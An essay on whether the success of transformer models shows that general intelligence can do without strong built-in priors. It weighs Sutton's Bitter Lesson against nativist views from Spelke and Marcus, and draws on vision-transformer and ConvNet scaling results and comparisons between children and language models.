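# Does the success of transformers show that general intelligence needs no strong built-in priors?

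## What counts as a built-in prior, and what each side claims

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes these weights until the outputs fit the data. Before training, engineers build almost no knowledge of the world into a transformer. They give it no concepts of objects or people, no map of space and no grammar. They then train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting systems hold conversations, write software and do mathematics. For decades, many researchers expected such abilities to require a good deal of built-in knowledge.

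The success of transformers bears on an old dispute about minds. Nativists hold that minds start with substantial structure specific to domains such as objects, number or language. Radical empiricists hold that general learning mechanisms build all such knowledge from perception, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* associates with John Locke and David Hume. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, data and computation while keeping its design much the same. Its advocates take transformers as evidence that strong built-in knowledge is unnecessary. Critics answer that the models need far more data than a child does, generalize unevenly, and get their structure from human text and tools. A fair amount of the disagreement is over what counts as built in.

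### Why no learner starts from nothing

Take a learner that has to work out a rule over three bits. Three bits make eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the learner has seen six of the eight cases. The answer was 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and 1 for 100 and 101. The six observations eliminate 252 of the 256 rules, which sounds like nearly finishing the job, but these four remain:

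| Rule that fits all six cases | Answer for 110 | Answer for 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| 1 only when the first bit is 1 and the second is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the first bit, except at 110 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy the first bit, except at 111 | 1 | 0 |

On each unseen case, two of the surviving rules give 0 and two give 1. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, no method of guessing could now do better than chance. Most people would pick the top row because it is the simplest to state. That preference is an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data. The six cases provide no support for it. Similarity doesn't settle the matter either, because 110 differs by one bit from both 010, where the answer was 0, and 100, where it was 1. A learner that relies on similarity needs a further assumption about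 which bits matter.

David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem (1996) generalizes this point by showing that no learning algorithm is best across all possible problems. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from it that every learner must start with some algorithm. He quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos on the different assumptions behind the main families of methods. Neural networks assume continuity, meaning that small changes in the input should mostly produce small changes in the output, while graphical models assume that some variables are independent of each other given the rest.

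Everyone in this debate accepts some inductive bias, but they disagree about its content and where it comes from. A *built-in prior* is an inductive bias that a designer or evolution put in place before any learning. A *learned prior* is one the learner acquired in earlier training and brings to a new task. Some people object that evolution is itself a slow kind of learning, in which case the distinction doesn't hold. Marcus calls this one of the weakest rejoinders he has heard. He replies that if "learning" covers all change over time, then rock formations are products of learning too.

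### What a transformer has before training

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets each position in a sequence draw information from other positions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each position holds a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there. The network multiplies this vector by three learned tables of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The rows of the matrix Q are the queries of all positions, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. QKᵀ compares every query with every key and gives one score per pair of positions. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so the weights in each row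 are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives each position a weighted average of the values.

For example, if two tokens have scaled scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the position takes in information mostly from the first token.

This designed structure carries assumptions. Which positions exchange information depends on their content, and engineers don't fix these links in advance. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a pattern it picks up at the start of a text is also available at the end. Attention on its own ignores order, so if the tokens are shuffled, the outputs are shuffled in the same way. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, reproduces a table of inductive biases that lists this property, "equivariance over permutations", for soft attention. Since word order matters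 in language, designers add position codes, numbers that mark where each token stands.

Transformers lack some of the assumptions built into convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. A convolutional network slides one small filter across the whole picture, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has no comparable built-in assumption about neighbours. When a language model processes a word, it can use only that word and the ones before it, because it has to predict the later ones. But at word 900 it can use word 3 about as easily as word 899, although some position codes favour nearby words. Transformers also have no built-in slot for objects, category of noun, or tree into which sentences must fit.

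Any list of built-in priors depends on where one draws the line. Marcus points out that nearly every AI system contains innate machinery that its makers do not acknowledge as innate, such as the number of layers, the learning rule, the learning rate and what the input units stand for. He writes cognition as a function *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*) of innate algorithms, innate representational formats, innate knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero and *a* to a bare minimum. In these terms, an untrained transformer has a fairly substantial *a* (attention, and the procedure that adjusts the weights), a small *r* (vectors, positions, a fixed vocabulary of tokens) and almost no *k*, and training supplies an enormous *e*.

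Attention is hard to classify as built in or not. Abigail See (2018), in *Deep Learning Structure and Innate Priors*, distinguishes structure that designers build into a model from structure that the model computes as it runs. She puts the alignments that attention produces in the second group, but says there is no easy line between the two. That seems right for the transformer, whose designers built in a mechanism for making connections and left the connections themselves to training.

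### Sutton's case against building knowledge in

The best-known argument for this kind of restraint, Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), predates the current models. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, argued from seventy years of AI history that general methods which exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, which is nearly true during a single project, when using human knowledge is one of the only ways to get ahead. Over a slightly longer period, however, much more computation becomes available.

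He takes his evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, with programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did far more computation beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that searched for edges or generalized cylinders, but they have since discarded those methods for trained networks.

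Sutton sees one pattern in these histories, with four steps. Researchers build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies them personally. In the long run progress levels off, and the added knowledge may even hold it back. Then a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He draws a piece of advice from it that goes beyond engineering thrift. The contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only the methods by which a machine could discover such things for itself. (He has since voiced doubts about whether language models, which learn from human writing, follow this advice.)

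Sutton's argument generalizes from cases he chose, and by his own account some of them include designed structure. The chess program had special hardware and software, and he grants that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Buckner thinks the argument is better interpreted as a test for new designs, under which researchers keep the structural changes that turn extra computation into extra performance. The transformer is a human design that passes this test very well, which makes it awkward evidence for the view that design does not matter.

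### What nativists and their allies want built in

Space, objects and agents, which Sutton would leave for machines to discover, are close to the top of the list of things that evolution gave to infants according to the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Her name for these early systems is *core knowledge*. On the strength of experiments with infants and young animals, Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts at least six of them:

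- places, with their distances and directions from one another
- objects, which are solid and move continuously
- agents, who cause things to happen and pursue goals efficiently
- social beings, who share experiences and form lasting relationships
- number, in an approximate form
- geometry, for recognizing things by their shape

In Spelke's account, these systems work from birth, automatically and unconsciously, and sit between perception and belief. An infant represents an object as solid even though solidity can't be seen and nobody has touched the object. She claims that children learn fast and flexibly *because* they have these systems. She does not count grammar among them, and describes language as something that infants learn slowly and that differs from core knowledge in critical ways. She also expects the list to stay short because, according to an email of hers that Marcus quotes,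 the infant needs more information with each additional system to figure out which one applies on a given occasion.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) turned this research into a programme for AI. Two of its ingredients, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, are "start-up software" that children have early on. The others concern learning. People build causal models of what they observe, compose new ideas from familiar parts (compositionality), and use earlier learning to speed up later learning. The paper illustrates what was missing in 2016 with PhysNet, a network that Facebook researchers trained to predict whether a small tower of blocks would fall. PhysNet matched people on simple photographs and beat them on synthetic images. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to make that single judgment about towers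 of two to four cubes, whereas people can go straight on to ask what would happen if the blocks were glued together or made of ice.

In "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People", Lake and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the ingredients are innate or learned, though people often cite the paper as a nativist manifesto. They allow that a network might acquire the ingredients from previous experience with related tasks, but they insist that the ingredients must be at work by the time a person or machine meets a new task.

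*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2017 with 27 commentaries. In one of them, *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017) at Google DeepMind accept the article's whole list of ingredients but attack its agnosticism. They worry that an agnostic will feel free to write the knowledge in by hand, which works only where somebody has already done the science. Physics and psychology have mature models to borrow, but nobody has a comparable model of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

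Botvinick and colleagues also discuss a program, built by Lake and others, that learned to draw unfamiliar handwritten characters from a single example. Its designers had given it the idea that characters consist of strokes. Lake and colleagues had complained that a rival neural network needed "extensive pretraining" to do something similar. Botvinick and colleagues reply that the designers got the idea of strokes from their own long experience of the world, so the hand-built program depended on pretraining too. This is a good reply to the complaint about fairness but a weaker one on efficiency, because a learner that inherits a prior, from a designer or from its genes, doesn't have to learn it again from data.

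Marcus wants more built in than Lake and colleagues commit themselves to. For a debate in 2017 he drew up ten candidates, roughly by joining the computational primitives from his own earlier book to concepts from Spelke's work:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
- the distinction between a type and its individual instances
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals
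- the affordances of objects, meaning what one can do with them
- spatiotemporal contiguity
- causality
- translational invariance (treating a pattern as the same wherever it appears)
- cost-benefit analysis

He later thought he should have added time, and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions. Of the items on his list, translational invariance was already standard in convolutional networks, and operations over variables would be useful for any subject matter, while the concepts of objects and obstacles apply only to a particular kind of world.

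### AlphaZero and the blank slate

The strongest evidence for the other side at the time was a family of game programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, and its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi the same way. In *Nature*, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as mastering Go "without human knowledge" and as "starting *tabula rasa*", from a blank slate.

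Marcus lists what the programmers supplied. They gave the system the rules of the game, a representation of the board, and Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores moves and countermoves along a branching tree and keeps statistics on how they turn out. The system did not learn this procedure. Its convolutional layers, with settings suited to Go, let it recognize a pattern of stones anywhere on the board. AlphaGo Zero also had a sampling method that exploited the rotations and reflections of a Go board, which the designers left out for chess because those symmetries do not hold there. Marcus compares all this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had less innate structure and was worse at board games. It had no rules, no tree search and no game-specific representation beyond the pixels, the score and the joystick moves.

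The inventory is hard to dispute, and "tabula rasa" was the wrong phrase. Marcus's argument from the inventory is less secure. His comparison depends on the Atari program failing at Go, but he only suspects that it would and cites no test. He also concedes that his positive argument is the weaker one, because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, gives each side some support. It learned to predict the consequences of moves instead of receiving the rules for its planning, but it kept the tree search.

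Marcus's opponent in the 2017 debate was Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and New York University and the person most closely associated with convolutional networks. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness hosted the event, titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* When the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the ten items, he answered that none of them needed to be innate. Marcus found this odd because LeCun's most famous work builds translational invariance into a network. According to Buckner, LeCun did accept in the discussion that future networks would probably not have to learn one structural constraint, local connectivity.

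LeCun explained his attitude more fully a few months later, in a discussion at Stanford with Christopher Manning, a specialist in language processing. See, who moderated, reports that LeCun called structure a "necessary evil" and Manning called it a "necessary good". LeCun argued that any structure rests on assumptions that are wrong for some of the data, and that the structure may soon be obsolete. He said a similar network without the constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. Manning wanted structure for that reason, because it lets a system learn more from less data. Both men could be right about the facts, but neither estimated how much longer the training would take or whether anyone could afford it.

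### A middle position

Buckner thinks the blank slate is nativists' caricature of their opponents. On his reading, Locke and Hume denied innate *ideas* but freely assumed innate *faculties* such as memory, imagination and reflection. Even the behaviourists had to assume that reflexes and attentional biases come before any association. In the moderate view, which he calls "origin empiricism", concepts come from experience through general-purpose operations that transform sensory input. The mind may start with any number of these operations, provided that none is specific to a subject such as faces or biological kinds. For AI, he recommends networks of several modules that play the roles of the classical faculties.

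He therefore judges innate structure mainly by how domain-specific it is. An innate system that responds only to flies and controls only a frog's tongue is highly specific, while a memory that can store anything is general. AlphaZero's tree search counts as general if it applies equally well to many other domains, but convolution settings tuned to Go are "more suspect". Translational invariance also counts as general, because it assumes much less about space than Euclid's geometry does and applies to non-spatial data too.

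Marcus would not accept this scoring. His *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022) lists as a myth the idea that people who think only domain-general things are innate are not really nativists. So he counts the attention mechanism as innate machinery and Buckner counts it as consistent with empiricism, though they agree on how it works. It is more useful to ask about *strong* priors in a narrower sense, meaning built-in content about particular domains such as objects, agents or grammar. Here the two still disagree in substance, since Marcus recommends hybrid systems with symbolic rules and structures from developmental psychology, and Buckner expects general mechanisms to be enough without them. Even this narrower sense has a blurred boundary, because "object" applies to so much of the world that Buckner himself ranks it as far more general than "disease" or "kinship".

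### Three senses of "unnecessary"

The claim that general intelligence needs no strong priors can mean that such intelligence is *possible* without them. One working example would prove this, however much data and electricity it used, and no number of failures could conclusively refute it. LeCun's remark about the unconstrained network that trains for longer is a claim of this kind.

"Needs no strong built-in priors" can also mean that learning without them is *practical*. Judging that claim means considering the data, computation and risk involved, and comparing the system with one that has more built-in structure and the same resources. Sutton makes this kind of claim, but about the long run, as computation keeps getting cheaper. The answer may differ between domains, because text is plentiful but a robot's falls are expensive. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on the side of a cliff.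 It might be able to learn its footing by experience, but doing so could kill it, so evolution can have good reason to build in something that an animal could in principle have learned.

It can also mean that *humans* do without them, which Spelke denies. A machine's success does not settle this, as the ibex example shows. Even if a network can learn to track objects from data alone, infants may still have the ability from birth. Buckner distinguishes explaining how a mind could do something from explaining how it actually does it. Nativists have argued that some abilities *cannot* come from certain kinds of data, and a proof of concept is enough to defeat such an argument. To explain how the mind actually works, a researcher also has to show that the features that let the network succeed correspond to features of the brain. Buckner is hopeful about finding such correspondences, though he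 grants that present networks have no bodies or developmental histories and are "at best, slivers of rational agents".

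## How data and computation take the place of designed structure

LeCun's remark that a network without the constraints works just as well but takes longer to train has a simple basis in probability theory. Suppose a learner wants to estimate some unknown quantity θ and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In logarithms, and for independent observations x₁, x₂ and so on, the rule is

log p(θ | data) = log p(θ) + Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | θ) + constant

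The prior term, log p(θ), stays the same throughout learning, while the sum keeps growing because each observation adds a term to it.

Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time. Statisticians often describe prior beliefs about a coin with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) is like having already seen *a* heads and *b* tails, so after *h* heads in *n* real tosses, the estimated probability of heads is (*a* + *h*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*). Beta(1, 1) treats every probability of heads as equally likely. Beta(80, 20) is a confident prior that is correct for this coin, and Beta(50, 50) is an equally confident prior that the coin is fair.

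| Prior | Estimate before any toss | After 8 heads in 10 | After 8,000 heads in 10,000 | Tosses needed to come within 0.01 of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 58 |
| Beta(80,20) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 2,900 |

The hundred imaginary tosses in Beta(50,50) outnumber the real ones ten to one after ten tosses, but make up only about 1% of the total after 10,000. The last column, which assumes that exactly 80% of the tosses come up heads, shows that the good prior needs 58 fewer tosses than Beta(1,1) and the bad one needs over 2,800 more. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that most methods stop helping at scale because they are "extra training data in disguise". This is literally true of a Beta prior, which has the same effect as adding imaginary tosses to the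 data.

But data can correct a prior only on questions they give evidence about. In the three-bit example, a million repeats of the six observed cases would leave the same four rules possible, and the answers for 110 and 111 would still depend entirely on the learner's bias. Ten thousand tosses of one coin give no information about a second coin unless the learner assumes that the two are alike. And if a prior gives the true answer a probability of zero, no amount of data can raise that probability.

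### Convolution against attention in image recognition

Engineers can compare networks with stronger and weaker priors, even though they don't write those priors as formulas. Images are useful for this comparison because convolution builds in an assumption about them, translational invariance, that attention does not. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks used convolutional networks to argue against Sutton. He wrote that human designers give these networks their translational invariance, and that making a network learn it too would increase the computation needed for learning "by many orders of magnitude".

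In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) built a network that had to learn most of the two-dimensional structure of images. They cut each picture into square patches, turned every patch into a vector and fed the sequence to a nearly standard transformer, with patches in the place of words. At 16 by 16 pixels per patch, a picture 224 pixels on a side becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The position codes start out with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches. The designers put in two-dimensional structure by hand only when they cut up the picture and when they stretched the position codes to fit pictures of another size.

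Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded from their tests of the Vision Transformer that "large scale training trumps inductive bias." When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, the model scored a few percentage points below ResNets (a standard family of convolutional networks) of comparable size, and its larger version did worse than its smaller one. With 14 million images, the two versions performed about equally. The larger one showed its full advantage only with Google's in-house collection of 303 million. It then reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same collection, and its training took about 680 core-days on Google's AI chips, compared with 9,900 for the ResNet. An even larger version reached 88.55% with 2,500 core-days.

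So Brooks's prediction failed. The network with less built-in structure took about a fifteenth as much compute to train, though Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training schedules and other settings also affect the amount of compute needed. The network also keeps part of the convolutional assumption, since it applies the same weights to every patch.

Many researchers took the result to mean that vision transformers do better at scale *because* they have fewer inductive biases. Later work undercuts this. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernized convolutional network that, after pre-training on a large dataset, equalled or beat similar-sized Swin Transformers, which restrict attention to local windows. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then took a purely convolutional design from around the time of the first Vision Transformer,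 left it unchanged, and pre-trained it on about 4 billion labelled images. They compared it with published results for vision transformers:

| Network | Main operation | ImageNet accuracy | Estimated pre-training cost (thousand TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolution | 90.3% | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | Attention | 90.2% | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Attention | 90.3% | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | Attention | 90.45% | 280 |

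A change to the fine-tuning raised the convolutional score to 90.4%. The best comparable network without the extra data had reached 86.8%, so much more data and computation made more difference than the choice between convolution and attention. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers had trained on a 3-billion-image version of the collection, and Smith and colleagues had optimized their network for the chip on which they estimated compute use.

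A mixture of the two operations did at least as well. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 90.88% with about two-thirds of the computation of ViT-G/14. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025), in its review of earlier work, still repeats that convolutional networks win when data are limited and that vision transformers "commonly outperform" them when data are plentiful. The claim about limited data is well supported, but the claim about plentiful data is true of old ResNets and not of the best convolutional networks.

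I don't think these results show that priors are useless. Smith and colleagues say that data and computation matter most for a "sensibly designed" model, by which they mean one that can express enough functions and trains stably. Several designs meet this condition, and with enough images their results nearly converge, much as the estimates for the coin did. All of them have weak priors in the sense of the previous section, and none contains the concept of an object. The comparison therefore shows that several weak priors are enough for classifying photographs, but not how much data or computation a strong, correct prior would save. ImageNet also favours learning from data, because its test photographs show the same thousand categories as its training photographs.

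### Fitting a transformer to its data

If the standard transformer is one adequate design among several, a better one may exist for any particular kind of data. Two studies from 2026 looked for such designs by changing a very small part of the network, its nonlinearities. These are fixed curves that a transformer applies to individual numbers between its learned tables of weights. Without them, most of the network would reduce to a single linear operation, so they strongly influence which functions it learns easily.

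In July, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced these curves with adjustable ones, each a chain of straight segments between movable points. They worked in two stages:

1. They trained several networks at once on a chosen dataset. The networks had different weights but shared the same curves, and the researchers adjusted the curves on examples held back from the training of the weights. This kept the curves from fitting the quirks of one network.
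2. They froze the curves, discarded the weights and trained a new network from scratch, on the same dataset or a different one.

The curves act as a built-in prior for the second network, though they were shaped by an optimization procedure rather than by an engineer's theory of the task.

The gains were large on small algorithmic tasks. Networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster, and their results depended less on the random starting weights. In a copying task, a standard transformer trained on sequences of up to 10 items failed completely on longer ones. A different position code helped, and adding curves tuned on sequences of up to 15 items helped further, but didn't solve the problem. Few of these benefits carried over beyond closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits reversed, and many tuned designs did worse than the standard transformer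 on other tasks. The gains for English text and computer code were small but transferred much better. The standard transformer seems to be close to a good design for language but far from one for arithmetic.

The November study, *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), covered seven datasets: web text, Wikipedia, children's stories, Shakespeare, Java, Python and school mathematics. The team trained more than 6,000 models and passed only 128 numbers from the first stage to the second. Curves tuned to a dataset improved results on all seven. Curves tuned on language did about as well as the standard ones on mathematics, but curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code. Within mathematics, tuning for a single type of question raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3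 points for a model that handled all types.

As a check, Teney and colleagues also tuned curves on scrambled text, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the structure. Those curves worked very poorly, so the curves that worked well must capture something about how the data are organized.

In one of their experiments, learning made up for a missing prior. They froze a four-layer network at its random starting weights, except for the tables that translate tokens into vectors and back. On a set of mathematics questions, it reached 22.3% accuracy with standard curves and 39.5% with tuned ones. When they trained the whole network, the scores were 86.2% and 87.0%. The prior built into the tuned curves therefore added 17 points when the network could hardly learn, but less than one point when all of it was trained.

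All of these models have between 40 and 120 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards. Some gains persisted with deeper models and moderately more data, but Teney and colleagues call it an open question whether scaling eventually removes them. The coin example suggests it might, at least where the training data cover the task. However, training on more short sequences doesn't determine how a model should copy longer ones.

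### The price of doing without

Brooks had five more objections to Sutton. People still have to design the network and its training procedure, and they have to assemble and label the data. He called it "sleight of hand" to count the result as a success without human knowledge when the human work has only moved elsewhere. He added that the gains from cheaper computation were slowing, that only very large companies could afford the training, and that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

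The best reply to the first of these points is that the work of designing a general method can be reused across many tasks. A hand-built module for colour constancy, which Brooks wanted, helps only with vision. The transformer was developed for language processing and needed very few changes for image recognition, so the ingenuity behind it has been useful well beyond its original purpose. Sutton himself says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that AI needs sophisticated algorithms, as long as they improve with more computation. This doesn't answer the complaints about electricity, labelling or who can afford the work.

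Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected that Sutton had left out data. According to Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, Welling argued that designers can leave most of their own assumptions out of a model if they have plenty of data, but must otherwise make up for the shortage with human knowledge. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off, where bias is error from wrong assumptions and variance is error from the luck of a small sample. If ten tosses of the 80% coin give only six heads, which happens about one time in eleven, the estimate is 0.58 under Beta(1,1) and 0.78 under Beta(80,20).

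Welling's example was self-driving cars, which he thought would need built-in knowledge such as the physics of the world. A simulator could supply the missing data instead. In the Sequoia interview, the host Sonya Huang says that many of the newest self-driving companies did most of their training that way. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, responds by asking how many engineers it took to build the simulator. I think this exchange supports Welling. A simulator does turn computation into data, but engineers wrote its physics, so the training still relies on knowledge that people built in.

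Michael Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once designers enforce the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests in the same exchange that Sutton's lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. I think this is about right, and it explains why methods that rely on data and computation instead of built-in structure did so well on language, for which nobody has a complete theory.

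Nielsen objects to Sutton's word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. Deep Blue, the chess program in Sutton's first example, searched about 200 million positions per second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, people building a chess program that year were right to include expert knowledge, even though Sutton was also right about what came later.

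### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton himself has since supported Brooks's point that human knowledge can enter through the training data. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether large language models bear out his lesson. Sutton called them a way of using massive computation but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects the supply of text to run out, and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. They would then be another knowledge-heavy method that worked well until other methods surpassed it.

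A language model learns to predict what a person would say next. Sutton thinks this differs from learning to predict what will happen next in the world, because people have a model of the world and the language model only mimics them. He adds that the language model has no goal beyond prediction and doesn't change its weights when something unexpected happens during use.

Patel replied that a system can learn by imitation first and from experience second. A system that learns by trial and reward has to succeed occasionally to get any reward. Training on human text gives it a prior, a set of reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right from the start. Patel pointed to models that had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

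Sutton objected to calling what a language model learns from text a "prior". He argued that prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, and that in predicting text there is no truth to be right about. This objection looks weak to me, because once engineers add a task with checkable answers, there is a truth, and they can measure whether the earlier training speeds up learning. He made a stronger argument that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a step in a proof, whereas a robot has to find out what its actions do. He also argued from history that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but "has always turned out to be bad", because researchers get locked into it. He favours evidence like AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by no longer training on human games, but that evidence comes from a game with known rules and unlimited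 practice, and few other tasks offer both.

By 2026 he was putting it more mildly. In the Sequoia interview he describes language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, and says that prior knowledge and learning should work together. He still holds that no system in the field learns a model of the world and then plans with it. MuZero looks like a counterexample because it planned with a learned model, but Javed narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself.

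If Sutton is right about text, the success of transformers is weaker evidence against built-in priors than it appears. Designers left out concepts of objects, people and space, but people who already had those concepts wrote the training text and organized it around them.

Sutton is now trying to build the alternative. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab with Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described current deep learning methods as "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. He and Javed want an agent that never stops learning. Current networks tend to lose what they learned before if they update all their weights on each new example. The founders propose to give every weight its own learning speed, which the system would adjust automatically,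 so that most weights hardly move. They would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety during ordinary training. This design has a good deal of built-in machinery, but all of it is for learning in general rather than for any particular subject.

Their target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Brooks used the same 20-watt figure against Sutton in 2019. Javed says current memory technology makes this impossible, but that it could become possible in five to ten years. So far it is a plan, and the language models it is meant to replace are much further along.

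Sutton says a single design that learns everything from movement to abstract planning is "within reach", and he hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years, but he gives no date for general AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives dates for advanced AI and revises them as evidence comes in.

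## What the gap between children and language models shows

Text gives language models a great deal of human knowledge, but they train on far more words than any child hears. A child who hears 5 million words a year has heard 50 million by the age of ten. English has roughly four tokens for every three words, so a model trained on 20 trillion tokens has seen about 15 trillion words, or 300,000 times as many as the child. The child's total is uncertain. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates for the first five years that range from 6 million to 60 million words, but even the highest leaves a very large gap.

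In the coin example, a learner with a flat prior needed 58 tosses to reach an estimate that a learner with the correct prior had before the first toss. By the same reasoning, children who learn to talk from so few words probably start with strong priors. But children learn from much more than words, and a model doesn't need all of its twenty trillion tokens just to learn to talk. It also learns chemistry, law, programming and dozens of languages from them, which is more than any ten-year-old knows.

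### What else children learn from

LeCun has answered the argument in talks by counting bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes per second, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes in total. At four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of training text are 0.8 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child has taken in slightly more. But much of the child's visual input is repetition, because each moment's view looks a lot like the last.

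Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language too, so sight doesn't seem to explain how children learn grammar. Pictures haven't helped small models with it either. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 10 or 100 million words. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the best model trained on images and text scored 55.8 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for the best text-only model. This is weak evidence, because half of the image model's word limit was used for text paired with pictures, and the organizers' image data may have held it back.

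Vision does help with the meanings of words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a camera that one child wore at intervals over about a year and a half. The network learned to match words such as "ball" to new pictures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, it did about as well as CLIP, an image model trained on far more data, though it struggled with things that vary a lot in appearance, such as toys.

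Children also choose what to learn from. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses eight-month-olds who repeatedly drop toys from a high chair and watch them fall. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks this makes it misleading to compare language models with children at all. She regards the models as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, which pass on what people have discovered, whereas children make discoveries by experimenting.

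Other people guide a child's learning as well. BabyLM tried to imitate this in 2025 by letting small models learn from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and the larger one graded them for coherence and creativity. The small model scored 54.4 on the language tasks, again below the best model that only read text. Such grades are a poor substitute for a parent's guidance, so this result doesn't show that social learning is unimportant.

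### How much a genome can hold

Children also inherit the results of evolution, which counts of words or bytes leave out. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals inherit most of their abilities. On his view, training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and individual learning combined, so comparing it with a child's learning alone is unfair.

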